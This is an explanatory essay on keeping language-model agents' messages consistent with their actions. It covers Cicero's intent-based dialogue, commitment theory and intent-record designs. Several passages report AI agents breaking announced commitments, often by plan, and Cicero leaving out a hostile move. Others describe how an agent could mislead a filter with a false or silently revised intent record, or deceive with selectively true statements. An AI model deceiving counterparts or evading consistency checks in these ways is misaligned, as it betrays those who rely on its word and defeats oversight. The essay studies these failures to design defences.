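# Building say-do consistency into general-purpose language-model agents

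## How Cicero tied its messages to its moves

Say-do consistency is the agreement between what an AI agent tells others it will do and what it then does. It matters when others plan around what the agent says, such as when a supplier ships goods because a purchasing agent wrote that payment would follow, or when two software agents split a job and each leaves the other's half alone. Cicero, a program that Meta presented in 2022, was an early attempt to build this consistency into a system that talks with people. It played the board game Diplomacy against human opponents and wrote its messages to them from the moves it planned to play. Today's agents mostly run on general-purpose language models and lack several of the parts that made Cicero's method work. Engineers don't yet know how much of this link between messages and actions they can rebuild without those parts.

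### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one European power on a map of 75 regions. Of these, 34 are supply centers, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Every turn, a player orders each army or fleet to stay put, move to a neighboring region, support another unit, or (for fleets) carry an army across water. When two equally supported units contest a region, usually neither gets in, so players need support from allies to make much progress. They negotiate in private, one-to-one conversations before each turn, then all submit their orders at the same moment. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) state in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that "All agreements are non-binding". A player can therefore promise support without having to give it, and the ally finds out whether the promise was kept only when the orders are in.

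### From plan to message

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, December 2022), the paper that introduced Cicero, describes a program with two main parts, a strategic reasoning module that chose moves and a dialogue model that wrote messages. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), divides the work into four steps: predict what everyone will do, refine the prediction by planning and settle on an intent, generate several candidate messages from that intent, and filter them.

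The prediction started from imitation. A model trained on human games estimated what each player was likely to do, given the board and the conversations so far. Imitation alone is gullible, though. Meta AI gives the case of an opponent who writes that he is glad Cicero has agreed to leave Paris. In the training games such sentences appear only after real agreements, so a pure imitator might well leave Paris, even if that is a blunder. The planning algorithm, piKL, corrects for this by assuming that each player i looks for a policy π (a probability for every possible action) that maximizes

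U(πᵢ) = u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here u is the player's expected score given what the others do, τ is the imitation model's policy, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A large λ keeps the prediction close to what people usually do after such a conversation, while a small λ makes it depend mostly on the player's self-interest.

After predicting the other players' moves, Cicero picked the action a with the highest value of u(a) + λ log τ(a), where λ was 0.003. The second term slightly favors moves that fit the conversation so far. On a scale where a solo win counts as 1 and the average player scores about 0.14, a move that the imitation model rates a hundred times less likely than another loses only about 0.014. A modest strategic gain could therefore outweigh the influence of whatever Cicero had already written.

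The link in the other direction, from the plan to the next message, was much tighter. What Bakhtin and colleagues call the intent consisted of the planner's chosen action and an action for the message's recipient. They formally define a message's intent, z, as the most likely set of actions that the sender and recipient will take, this turn and over the next few, if nobody writes anything further. Cicero's half of the intent was the move it meant to play. The planner passed along a single action rather than a range of options, which Brown and colleagues say was "to avoid inconsistency between dialogue and behavior".

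The partner's half worked more like a request. Cicero kept only the partner actions that were at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, according to both the planner's prediction and a model of what people tend to talk about at such a point. It then chose the one that was best for itself. If Cicero was playing France and chose to have England support a French move into Burgundy, the dialogue model would produce something like a friendly question to England about that support.

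Intents also covered later turns, but Cicero did not plan those moves. To save time, and because the future board was so uncertain, the team used a model that imitates human players to fill them in, so Cicero's messages about the next year were based on what a person in its position might do.

Writing messages from its real plan made Cicero as honest as the design allowed and helped it coordinate, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it could also reveal to a victim where the attack would come. People seldom announce an attack truthfully, so the dialogue model had few human examples to follow when the plan was hostile. One of the paper's illustrations shows what the model tended to do instead. Playing England, Cicero wrote to Russia under two different plans. One plan put an army in Norway and also sent a fleet against Russia in the Barents Sea, and the other took Norway and helped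 France into Belgium. Under both plans, Cicero wrote the same message word for word, asking whether Russia would mind an English army in Norway. The question was consistent with the hostile plan but left out the fleet.

Filters then screened out candidates that were nonsensical, conflicted with the intent or were strategically harmful. Cicero recomputed its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and played its most recent intent when the turn ended.

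### Labeling human messages with intents

The dialogue model was a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that Meta's team trained further on 40,408 online Diplomacy games containing about 12.9 million messages. To learn to write from an intent, the model needed each message labeled with one, and human players don't provide such labels. The orders that sender and recipient entered at the end of the turn would be the wrong label whenever the sender was lying or later messages changed somebody's plans. Lying is the more damaging case for say-do consistency, because a model trained on liars' orders would learn to offer support when the intent is to attack. It would then write deceptive messages even if the planner gave it the moves it actually intended to make.

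So the team trained a separate model to predict orders from dialogue, and used its predictions as labels. To keep lies out of that model's training data, they used a dialogue model to estimate, for every turn, the probability that the next turn would open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of training turns with the highest scores and treated the rest as the "truthful" subset. Lies that nobody would have noticed or complained about presumably stayed in. To deal with changed plans, they cut each conversation off right after the message they wanted to label and added two invented messages, one from each side, both reading "I've entered those orders." The labeling model thus predicted what the two players would do if they had just agreed and stopped talking.

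Cicero's developers checked the labels on 194 messages that they had marked by hand with the orders each one mentions. A basic version of the labeling model produced those orders for 77% of the messages. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and using the truthful subset raised it to 97%. The lie detector therefore accounted for the last four points, or about eight messages.

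### How often the messages matched the plan

Two expert Diplomacy players rated unfiltered messages in 126 game situations to test whether intents made a difference. They compared Cicero's dialogue model with two cut-down versions, one that received the game state but no intent, and a plain language model that received only the conversation.

| Dialogue model | Consistent with plan | Consistent with game state | High quality |
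|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 76% | 62% | 21% |
| With game state | 83% | 84% | 29% |
| With game state and intents (Cicero) | 93% | 87% | 37% |

The plain model had no access to the plan, yet 76% of its messages passed the plan check, probably because many Diplomacy messages, such as greetings or questions about what France wants in Belgium, are compatible with almost any plan. The failures are more informative. Of 126 messages per model, 30 from the plain model failed the plan check, compared with 21 from the model with game state and 9 from Cicero. Adding game state accounted for most of the improvement in consistency with the board, while adding intents more than halved the remaining conflicts with the plan.

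The test was small. Both raters were co-authors of the paper and had picked the situations themselves for being interesting, though they did not know which model had written which message. They compared each message with the plan Cicero held when it wrote the message, not with the orders it finally submitted, so the 93% measures only whether its messages matched its plans at the time.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 anonymous online games and averaged a score of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful" but note that it occasionally contradicted its own plans. The scores are weak evidence that honest talk wins games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis in which Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather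 than better communication.

### What a general agent is made of

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. A general agent is a general-purpose language model that runs in a loop, sending messages and taking actions, usually through tool calls. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent "plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats" until it finishes the task or needs a person. For example, an agent asked to file travel receipts reads each photo, enters the amount in the company's system, notices that the system has flagged a hotel bill, and asks whether it should look up the expense policy.

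The software around the model is called the harness. According to Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, the harness assembles what the model reads, splits the model's output into text replies and tool calls, applies permissions, runs the tools and feeds the results back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt contains instructions, tool definitions, a description of the working environment and the user's message. The model produces some reasoning, then either a tool call or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A message to the user ends the turn.

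The harness receives the reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can read but the harness cannot. Memory is mostly the prompt, which includes the earlier messages and tool calls. When the prompt grows too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version, part of which is also encrypted. Other designs add notes that the model writes to files or, as in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a permanent log of events that the harness can consult later.

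### What does not carry over

Cicero's intents could contain only moves from a closed list of legal actions, each written in a fixed notation. "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" therefore corresponds to exactly one order, and it is easy to check whether that order is among the moves. A general agent has a list of tools, but their inputs are open-ended. Codex's shell tool takes any command a computer will run. Anthropic gives every tool the same interface, which takes a name and an input and returns a string, so that developers can attach tools nobody has thought of yet. If an agent writes to a colleague that it will "clean up the database tonight", many command sequences would keep that promise, and some that look very similar would wreck the database.

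Cicero also had a planner separate from its dialogue model, which received the finished plan as input before it wrote a message. In a general agent, one model produces the reasoning, the tool calls and the messages. Codex gives its model a tool called update_plan, which resembles Cicero's intent but may do very little. In agcodex, a Codex offshoot, the code in *plan_tool.rs* only passes the list of steps on for display and returns the words "Plan updated". A programmer notes in a comment above the function that it "doesn't do anything useful" beyond making the model write a plan down. Plan Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code, goes further by having the user review and approve the whole plan before the model acts on it, but the same model still writes the plan, carries it out and reports on it.

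Cicero also followed a rule of playing its latest plan. Diplomacy made this easy because each turn has one deadline and one set of orders, so the program could submit its current intent. A general agent has no such moment, because it chooses each tool call separately from whatever the prompt contains by then, and a plan from twenty steps earlier is one more piece of text in that prompt. Developers can instead write the sequence of steps into code, which Liu calls a workflow, but then the model no longer decides what to do next, and letting it decide is most of the reason for using an agent.

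Duffy and colleagues ran something close to a test of how much the closed list of legal moves achieves by itself. They had general-purpose models from 2025 play Diplomacy with full negotiation and no special training. Their harness printed every legal move in the prompt and kept a private diary for each model, but it had no separate planner and no rule tying the orders to an earlier intent. The tested model always played France. One language model picked out the promises France made in negotiation, and another checked them against the orders that followed. Over eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2.

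These figures are not directly comparable with Cicero's 93%, which compares messages with plans rather than moves, and nobody ran Cicero through the same judge. The judging was also rough, with 84% raw agreement between judges in a reliability check on 50 messages. The models may have broken some promises through incompetence. Even when given the legal moves, the models in the main benchmark wrote invalid orders 6% to 14% of the time. They made errors especially often in orders to support another unit, and promises of support were among those they broke most.

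## What it means for an agent to do what it says

An agent's messages can match its plans well but its final moves poorly, so a definition of say-do consistency has to distinguish between the two comparisons. Cicero's messages were compared with its plans.

When an agent speaks, its plan is what it intends to do, and its message is what it tells someone else it will do. Its action is what it then does. A message is sincere if it matches the plan, and an action is faithful if it matches the message. Sincerity depends only on the moment of speaking, but nobody can judge fidelity until it is time to act.

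Suppose a company's purchasing agent writes to a supplier on Wednesday that it will order 500 units on Friday, and the supplier buys materials because of that message. The supplier can't see the agent's plan, only whether an order arrives on Friday.

### Four combinations

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded plan, message and action separately in games among five language-model agents. In each round, every agent privately wrote down what it meant to do and what it would announce. The agents then announced their actions in turn, and chose what to do after seeing all the announcements. In the purchasing example, where the message is always "500 units on Friday", comparing plan, message and action gives four outcomes.

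| Plan on Wednesday | Action on Friday | Sincere | Faithful | Label used by Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 500 units | Orders 500 units | Yes | Yes | Fully honest |
| Order 500 units | Finds a cheaper offer and orders nothing | Yes | No | Impulsive deviation |
| Order nothing, and use the supplier's quote to bargain with a rival | Orders 500 units because the rival won't bargain | No | Yes | Intended deceptive |
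| Order nothing, and use the supplier's quote to bargain with a rival | Orders nothing | No | No | Premeditated deception |

Separating planned deviations from "impulsive" ones is useful because different checks catch them, though "impulsive" is an odd word for an agent that switched suppliers after a careful comparison. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each of them to order the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game, and in more than 90% of those cases its private plan already described the deviation. A filter that compared announcements with plans could have stopped most of them. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. When the same model broke its word in this game, its plan had described the deviation in only 4.5% of cases. The filter would have passed nearly all of those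 announcements because they matched the plan at the time.

Shi and colleagues warn that the private plans are text the model generated and may not reflect the computation behind its choices. Their formula would also count some cases as premeditated that they write should not count. For example, an agent might plan to order nothing, announce 500 units and then order 200, following neither its plan nor its message. This cannot happen in games with only two possible actions, which produced their highest rates.

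Other researchers use a one-link definition. An earlier paper, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), counted any action that differed from the announcement as a lie and found that nine models lied in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The experimenters assigned the announcements, which therefore didn't reflect the models' own plans, so the figure measures only fidelity. Under the same definition, the purchasing agent that found a cheaper offer would be lying, while the one that was bargaining in bad faith would not.

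### Promises and commitments

Some messages make a promise as well as describing a plan. *What is a Speech Act?* (Searle, 1965) sets out the conditions for a sincere promise. The speaker and hearer must be able to communicate normally, with nobody joking or under threat, and the speaker must express that he or she will do some future act. The hearer must want the act done, the speaker must believe this, and it must not be obvious to both that the act would happen anyway. The speaker must intend to do the act (the sincerity condition) and intend the words to create an obligation to do it (the essential condition). Finally, the speaker must mean the hearer to recognize these intentions from the words, and the language must conventionally use those words for promising.

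On this account, an insincere promise is still a promise, because Searle weakens the sincerity condition so that the speaker only has to take responsibility for intending the act. A purchasing agent that never meant to order the 500 units has therefore still promised them. The requirement that the hearer wants the act separates promises from threats. If the agent writes that it will cancel the contract unless a late delivery arrives by Monday, say-do consistency covers that message too, but the supplier is not owed the cancellation.

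Computer scientists who design multi-agent systems, in which separately built programs interact, kept the idea of obligation but dropped most of the psychology. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), where the debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about the condition p, and G is the group whose norms apply and which settles disputes. Singh insists that whether p is met depends on the state of the world rather than anyone's state of mind, unless p is itself about a mental state, so committing to make the sky green is different from committing to make it look green to the creditor.

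Fornara and Colombetti's *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (2002) gives a practical reason for not relying on agents' mental states. When competing companies build the agents, nobody can safely assume anything about how another company's agent reasons. The paper makes each commitment a data object that every party can inspect, and it adds time, which Singh had set aside for simplicity. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas into a six-part definition, which fits the purchasing example if the agent adds a condition about price.

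| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The purchasing agent |
| Creditor | The supplier |
| Condition | The supplier confirms the quoted price by Thursday |
| Action | Order 500 units |
| Time window | Friday |
| Release | The supplier lets the agent off |

In Fornara and Colombetti's scheme, this commitment starts as conditional and becomes active when the supplier confirms the price. It is fulfilled when the order is placed, or violated if Friday ends without one. If the supplier never confirms, the commitment lapses without being violated. Other commitments have to hold throughout a period. A supplier that guarantees its price for a week violates that commitment as soon as it raises the price during that week.

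A commitment can also arise from a short reply. Fornara and Colombetti treat a request as a "precommitment", which the other party turns into a commitment by accepting. If the supplier asks whether the agent can order 500 units by Friday, and the agent answers "Yes, sure", the terms of the commitment appear only in the supplier's message. A program that looks for promises therefore has to read both sides of the conversation. It also has to ignore many sentences that resemble promises. Tang and colleagues exclude statements of ability ("I can place orders"), suggestions to the user, and remarks about what the agent is doing now ("let me check that").

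These accounts disagree about who can end a commitment. In Singh's account, the debtor can cancel if the group's policy permits it, and the creditor or the group can release the debtor. In Fornara and Colombetti's, only the creditor can cancel. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* falls between the two. Its life cycle lets the debtor end the commitment by cancelling before the condition holds, but treats cancelling afterwards as a violation. That seems right for purchasing, since a supplier has less reason to buy materials before it has confirmed the price.

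### What say-do consistency leaves out

An agent can be consistent in this sense and still be dishonest. If it falsely tells the supplier that a rival has offered a lower price, it has lied about a fact but said nothing about what it will do. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* similarly distinguishes taking a position on a supposed fact from owing somebody an action.

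An agent can also mislead by leaving things out. The purchasing agent may order its 500 units on Friday as announced, without having disclosed its plan to drop the supplier the following week. Cicero did something similar when it asked Russia about the army in Norway without mentioning the fleet. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) reports that some top Diplomacy players deceive intentionally without ever saying anything untrue.

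Predictions are harder to tell apart from intentions and promises, because "we will order 500 units on Friday" can be any of the three. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, distinguishes them by what the speaker owes. Someone who predicts their own behavior must not mislead, must have reasonable grounds, and must give a warning if the prediction is likely to be wrong. Someone who states an intention owes much the same. Only a promise obliges the speaker to do what they said.

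Owens argues that reliability isn't what distinguishes stating an intention from predicting what one will do. In his example, you would enjoy a party only if I stayed away, and I tell you that I can't go because my doctor expects a vaccine to keep me in bed. This may be a safer forecast than any statement about my intentions, but if I recover early I am free to go, perhaps after warning you. If I had assured you that I intended to stay away, I might have had to do so even after recovering.

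An agent's message about somebody else's behavior can only be a prediction or a report. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) builds a theory on the rule that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." If a human manager has to approve every order, a purchasing agent can promise to submit the request on Friday, but it can only predict that the order will go through.

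Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out, as when a chatbot that runs only when the user writes says it will send a reminder tomorrow. The purchasing agent's message would be empty if the agent had no ordering tool and no way to pass the order to a person. An empty promise will also fail on fidelity, but anyone who knows the agent's setup can spot it on Wednesday without waiting for Friday.

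An honest change of mind is the most important of these neighboring cases, because agents are supposed to respond to new information. If the purchasing agent had only stated an intention, a prompt warning on Thursday would be enough. If it had made a commitment, a warning would help the supplier limit its losses, but the agent would still be bound unless the supplier released it. The exact words often don't show which it was. Owens notes that a speaker can avoid the obligation by adding "but I'm not promising". But a speaker can also be bound without using the word "promise", under a principle of T. M. Scanlon's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes. Roughly, if a speaker deliberately gives someone an assurance they want, and both understand this, the speaker must do what they said unless the other person consents otherwise. On that view, telling the supplier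 to go ahead and buy materials would probably bind the agent.

When Shi and colleagues mixed language models in their repeated games, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, which doesn't commit the sender to anything. This mismatch produced payoff gaps in the first round that lasted through all ten. Agents from different companies would therefore need to mark which of their statements are commitments.

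### Hard cases

Suppose the purchasing agent tries to order on Friday but the supplier's website is down all day. The agent's message was sincere, but fidelity failed because the action did not match it. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that a broken commitment can be an honest mistake, but that a Diplomacy player may also claim to have mistyped an order to cover up a betrayal. The order log would look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing what the player planned. They also count an unannounced change of plan as deception, even when the player meant no harm, because the ally still relies on the old message.

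A lie that comes true causes the opposite problem. If the rival refuses to bargain and the agent places the order after all, any check that compares messages with actions will record a success, even though the agent would have let the supplier down if the rival had offered a better price. A supplier that relies on a record full of such successes will trust the agent more than it should.

We can treat a message as a set M of every course of action that fits what the agent said, and call an action faithful if it lies in M. If an agent tells a supplier it will order 500 units on Friday, the literal reading excludes ordering on Thursday evening or ordering 510 units, but the supplier probably wouldn't mind getting the order a few hours early. The two sides may disagree about what M includes, so they would do well to agree on tolerances before anyone starts checking.

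Other deviations clearly fall outside M and still hurt nobody. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group of five Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 each, almost the 3.00 that players get when everyone orders the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often but ordered the expensive dish, and earned 2.00. Both groups failed on fidelity, because say-do consistency is about whether others can rely on a message, even when breaking it leaves everyone better off.

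A vague message is a bigger problem for the definition. If the agent writes that it hopes to place a sizeable order soon, M contains almost everything, including ordering nothing this month, so the message counts as both sincere and faithful whatever happens. Leaving out the deadline has a similar effect. Under Fornara and Colombetti's rules, a commitment to order at some point is violated only when its time window closes, so a commitment with no end date can stay open for as long as the system runs.

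Many messages don't fully specify an action. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators extract the moves from 8,878 Diplomacy utterances. Of these, 4,412 contained no move, and only 598 of the other 4,466 included everything the annotation asked for. The rest lacked details such as the unit's location, or were agreements that didn't restate what the player was agreeing to. Readers could often fill the gaps from the board or the conversation, but readers of a business email have no board to consult. A consistency rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many messages the agent's actions could have contradicted, and an agent rewarded for consistency could raise its score just by being vaguer.

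### From matching the plan to keeping the promise

Cicero's design suggests that developers might secure fidelity by way of sincerity. A general agent could write an intent record, a structured statement of its planned actions that the system stores outside the message, and then compose its messages from that record. The case for doing so rests on a short argument:

1. The agent's messages match its intent record.
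2. The intent record states what the agent will do.
3. So the agent's messages state what it will do.

The argument is valid. Let R be the set of actions that the record allows and a the action the agent takes. The first premise is that R lies entirely inside M, and the second is that a is in R, so a is in M, as fidelity requires. A partial overlap between R and M isn't enough. If the record is "order 500 units, or nothing if the rival is cheaper", a message that announces only an order of 500 units overlaps with the record but may still be false, because the agent may order nothing.

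Before a message goes out, a program can test the first premise by comparing the message with the record. The second premise is about future behavior, so the record can't establish it. Accidents such as the website failure can make it false, but two more fundamental threats come from the agent itself.

Private reasoning can make the second premise false when the agent writes the record. Private reasoning is any computation behind the agent's choice that the filter, the monitor or the other parties cannot read. A purchasing agent could privately decide to order nothing, enter "order 500 units" in its record, and send a message that matches the record. The filter would approve the message even though it is a lie. Burgess makes it a basic assumption that one agent cannot observe the inside of another.

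The record can also be wrong without any deceit. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models form internal representations of a writer's intentions and that these steer the text that follows. He cites a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Researchers could control which kind of review the network wrote by fixing that unit at a high or low value. But Andreas notes that a model doesn't start with a fixed set of beliefs. Information about the speaker it is imitating builds up as it produces each word, and beliefs and desires may be hard to separate inside a single network. A general agent might therefore write "order 500 units on Friday" in its record before its internal state determines whether it will place the order.

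The second premise can become false later through plan revision, which is a change to the record after the agent has sent a message based on it. Suppose the record was accurate on Wednesday, and on Thursday the agent finds a cheaper offer and changes the entry to "order nothing". The old record no longer matches what the agent will do, and the new record doesn't match Wednesday's message, so the argument fails with either one. A filter that checks only outgoing messages won't detect this, because the agent has sent nothing new.

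Some revisions are sensible, and philosophers and computer scientists have theories about when an agent should reconsider an intention. But the agent can revise its intentions alone, which is a problem for the supplier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Thomas Hobbes saw the same problem in promises to oneself. He argued that whoever can bind can also release, so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". A commitment avoids this problem because it gives the creditor the power of release. An intent record that the agent can edit freely has no creditor, even if the supplier has already bought materials because of a message based on that record.

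## Declaring a structured intention before speaking

An intent record can constrain what an agent says only if the agent writes it before the message. If the agent wrote the message first, the record would only summarize the message, and the two would match regardless of what the agent meant to do.

### The procedure

The mechanism has four steps:

1. The agent chooses an action, using its instructions and what it has learned so far.
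2. It writes the action into the intent record.
3. It generates the message from the record.
4. When the time comes, it carries out the action in the record.

On Wednesday morning, the purchasing agent's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Place an order with the supplier |
| Quantity | 500 units |
| Maximum price | $12 per unit |
| Condition | The supplier confirms the quoted price by 5 p.m. on Thursday |
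| Time | Friday, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. |
| Expiry | Thursday at 5 p.m. without a confirmation, otherwise Friday at 5 p.m. |
| Recipients told | The supplier, Wednesday at 10:40 a.m. |

The agent fills in every field except the list of recipients before it writes the message, and the harness adds the recipient when it sends the message. The agent would then write that it will order 500 units on Friday if the supplier confirms the price by Thursday evening. It can leave out the maximum price. If the plan changes, the list of recipients shows whom the agent has to warn.

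*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) traces this idea to the belief-desire-intention model of the 1990s, in which an agent sticks to a plan it has adopted while the plan's conditions hold, because replanning at every disturbance would make it unpredictable. *Proactive AI* (2026) makes a similar point, citing the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that plans are partial commitments that save an agent from deciding everything afresh. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* holds that a language model may draft the plan, but the software around it should adopt, monitor and revise it by explicit rules. How well the recorded intention guarantees what the agent will do depends on how much of this work the developer moves from the model to that software.

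### One model or two

The simplest version uses one model throughout. It writes the record with a tool call and then writes the message, with the record and everything else still in its prompt. This guarantees very little about the message, because the rival's cheaper quote and the model's own earlier reasoning could also affect the wording.

A developer can instead have a second model do the writing, giving it only the record and the conversation with the supplier. Cicero worked roughly this way. *BEAGLE* (2026), which simulates learners, has a similar split. Its Strategist writes a goal, a mindset and a directive, and its Executor, which has its own memory, turns them into the next action.

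A separate speaker can misread the record, but it has no access to plans outside it. The speaker will still repeat any lie the planner put in the record. The split also slows the conversation. If the supplier asks whether the agent would take 600 units at a discount, the record has no entry for that, so the speaker has to go back to the planner.

### Typed fields or free text

Ordinary prose can record any plan, but someone has to interpret it before comparing it with a message or an action. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, describe the same difficulty in price negotiations, where an agent that mentions a price in free text may be making a binding offer, floating a hypothetical or citing the market. They therefore gave their models one tool for making offers, which takes a price, and another for sending messages,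 which takes any text. Their simulator could then log every offer in 15,000 negotiations without interpreting any text. Separating the tools doesn't make the messages truthful, since an agent can still write that $80 would be fine and then formally offer $95.

With typed fields, a few lines of code can confirm that the agent ordered the 500 units in its record. But the fields cover only what the developer thought of. "Clean up the database tonight" has no obvious quantity or price, and a field that contains only "clean up" is free text again. A reasonable compromise is to use typed fields for the terms that others rely on, such as amounts and deadlines, and put the rest in a note that a person or another model has to judge.

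### Private or published

If the company that runs the agent keeps the record private, its own filter and monitor can use it, but the supplier has to trust that they do. Publishing the record lets the supplier compare it with the order and keep a copy to detect later edits.

It also reveals the $12 maximum, which the supplier would presumably then charge. Cicero faced a similar problem because honest messages risked showing a victim where it would attack. The company could publish only the fields that the message relies on, which would protect its bargaining position but also hide any plan to drop the supplier next week.

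### What the executor may do

Whichever of these choices is made, what happens on Friday depends on the executor, the component that carries out actions. If the executor accepts any tool call the model makes, the fourth step of the procedure isn't binding, because the model selects its action again on Friday.

A stricter executor blocks any tool call that the record doesn't list. The agent then can't order 300 units or buy from the rival. But blocking calls doesn't force the agent to make any, so it can still order nothing, which is the breach the supplier fears most.

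To prevent that, the executor has to place the order itself. At 9 a.m. on Friday, it checks that the supplier confirmed the price, then submits the order without asking the model again. As long as nobody has changed the record and the ordering system works, the action stays within the limits in the record. The second premise of the earlier argument, that the record describes what the agent will do, then holds regardless of the model's private reasoning.

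This arrangement makes the agent less flexible. If an email on Friday morning reports a fire at the supplier's factory, the executor places the order anyway, unless someone wrote a condition for that case. Developers could let the model cancel before the deadline, but then the supplier again depends on the model's decision. The harness also restricts only the actions that go through it, so an agent with a web browser might buy from the rival's website without calling the ordering tool.

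### What the record leaves uncovered

Even if the executor places the order on Friday exactly as recorded, the agent could cancel it on Monday, after the record has expired. The agent could also forward the supplier's confidential quote to the rival, since no field mentions the quote. An executor that checks only orders would allow this, but one that checks every tool call would need an entry for each routine email.

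Loose conditions are another gap. If the recorded intention is "order 500 units if stock levels still justify it", and the agent judges the stock levels, it can order nothing and still be consistent with the record. A message repeating that condition would be sincere but almost useless to the supplier. Conditions that the supplier or a program can check, such as a price confirmation, leave the agent much less room to avoid ordering.

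The record also doesn't determine what the agent leaves unsaid. A speaker has to choose which parts of the plan to put into words, and *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes a way for a cooperative robot to choose. The robot keeps a model of what an observer believes about its plan, and selects the statement o that maximizes

H(P_R, P_H) − H(P_R, P_H | o)

Here P_R is the robot's actual plan, P_H is the observer's estimate of it, and H measures how badly the estimate predicts the plan. In tests, participants guessed the robot's intention much faster when it chose its statements this way. On average, the most informative statements were about actions that directly achieve the goal. An agent trying to mislead could use the same calculation to choose the true statement with the lowest value, and every sentence it wrote would still match the record.

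### Two systems with parts of this design

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries negotiating tariffs and trade shares, and introduces an agent called TACTIC. Before TACTIC speaks, its planner writes a structured intent containing a product to focus on, a main demand, a limit on concessions and a fallback. The agent then writes its reply and, when appropriate, a formal proposal. An ordinary program checks that the proposal is feasible and consistent with the current intent. For the conversation, TACTIC relies on a prompt instruction that the response "should remain consistent with your current Intent Plan". The agent could therefore tell a partner that it will never cut a certain tariff while its intent allows that cut.

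The simulator acts as a strict executor for signed agreements. It translates them into a fixed format (parties, product, direction of trade, type of term, size and duration), rejects invalid terms and applies the rest, so neither country can reconsider whether to honor what it signed. Restricting the executor in this way ensures that valid terms are attempted, but the goods may still not arrive in full, because the simulator rations supply when an exporter's customers together request more than it can produce.

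TACTIC scored 68.8 out of 100 on the benchmark's economic index, compared with 57.1 for a simpler prompted agent that had reached agreement 75% of the time. When Kong and colleagues added TACTIC's components one at a time, the planner raised the score from 59.0 to 63.9. These figures measure the value of the deals, so we can't infer from them whether writing an intent first made the conversation more truthful.

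*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates decisions from wording more strictly in TERMS-Bench, which tests language models as negotiators. The tested model haggles over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. On each turn, fixed formulas with some randomness determine whether this counterpart accepts, walks away or makes an offer, and at what price. The simulator then draws a tone and a bargaining posture, and GPT-5.2 writes the message last. Its prompt presents the action and price as already fixed, requires it to repeat the exact price, and forbids new numbers, deadlines or factual claims. If GPT-5.2 fails to produce a usable message, the simulator sends a template. The simulator always uses the price from the formulas, so the wording can't directly alter the counterpart's move.

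This is easier than the purchasing case because an offer takes effect as soon as the other side accepts it, leaving no gap like the one between Wednesday and Friday in which the counterpart could change its plan. A formula also has no private plan that differs from its output.

The wording still affects the other side. One version of the counterpart always sounds tense and pressing, however urgent its situation is. In others, its tone accurately signals how tough a negotiator it is. Zhang and colleagues found that all 13 tested models captured less of the available gains with these signals than with a neutral tone, with drops of 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. They attribute this partly to models conceding too much in response to warmth. A record that fixes only the action and the price therefore leaves out wording that changes how the recipient behaves.

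### Why an announcement does not bind

If the executor is free to ignore the record, an announcement based on it is cheap talk. The standard theory of cheap talk comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender who knows some fact sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The model always has an equilibrium, called babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

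Messages can be informative if the two sides' interests are close enough. In Crawford and Sobel's main example, the fact is a number m, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to m, and the sender wants one equal to m + b. If b is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium. If b is smaller, the sender can credibly report which of several ranges m falls in, but never its exact value.

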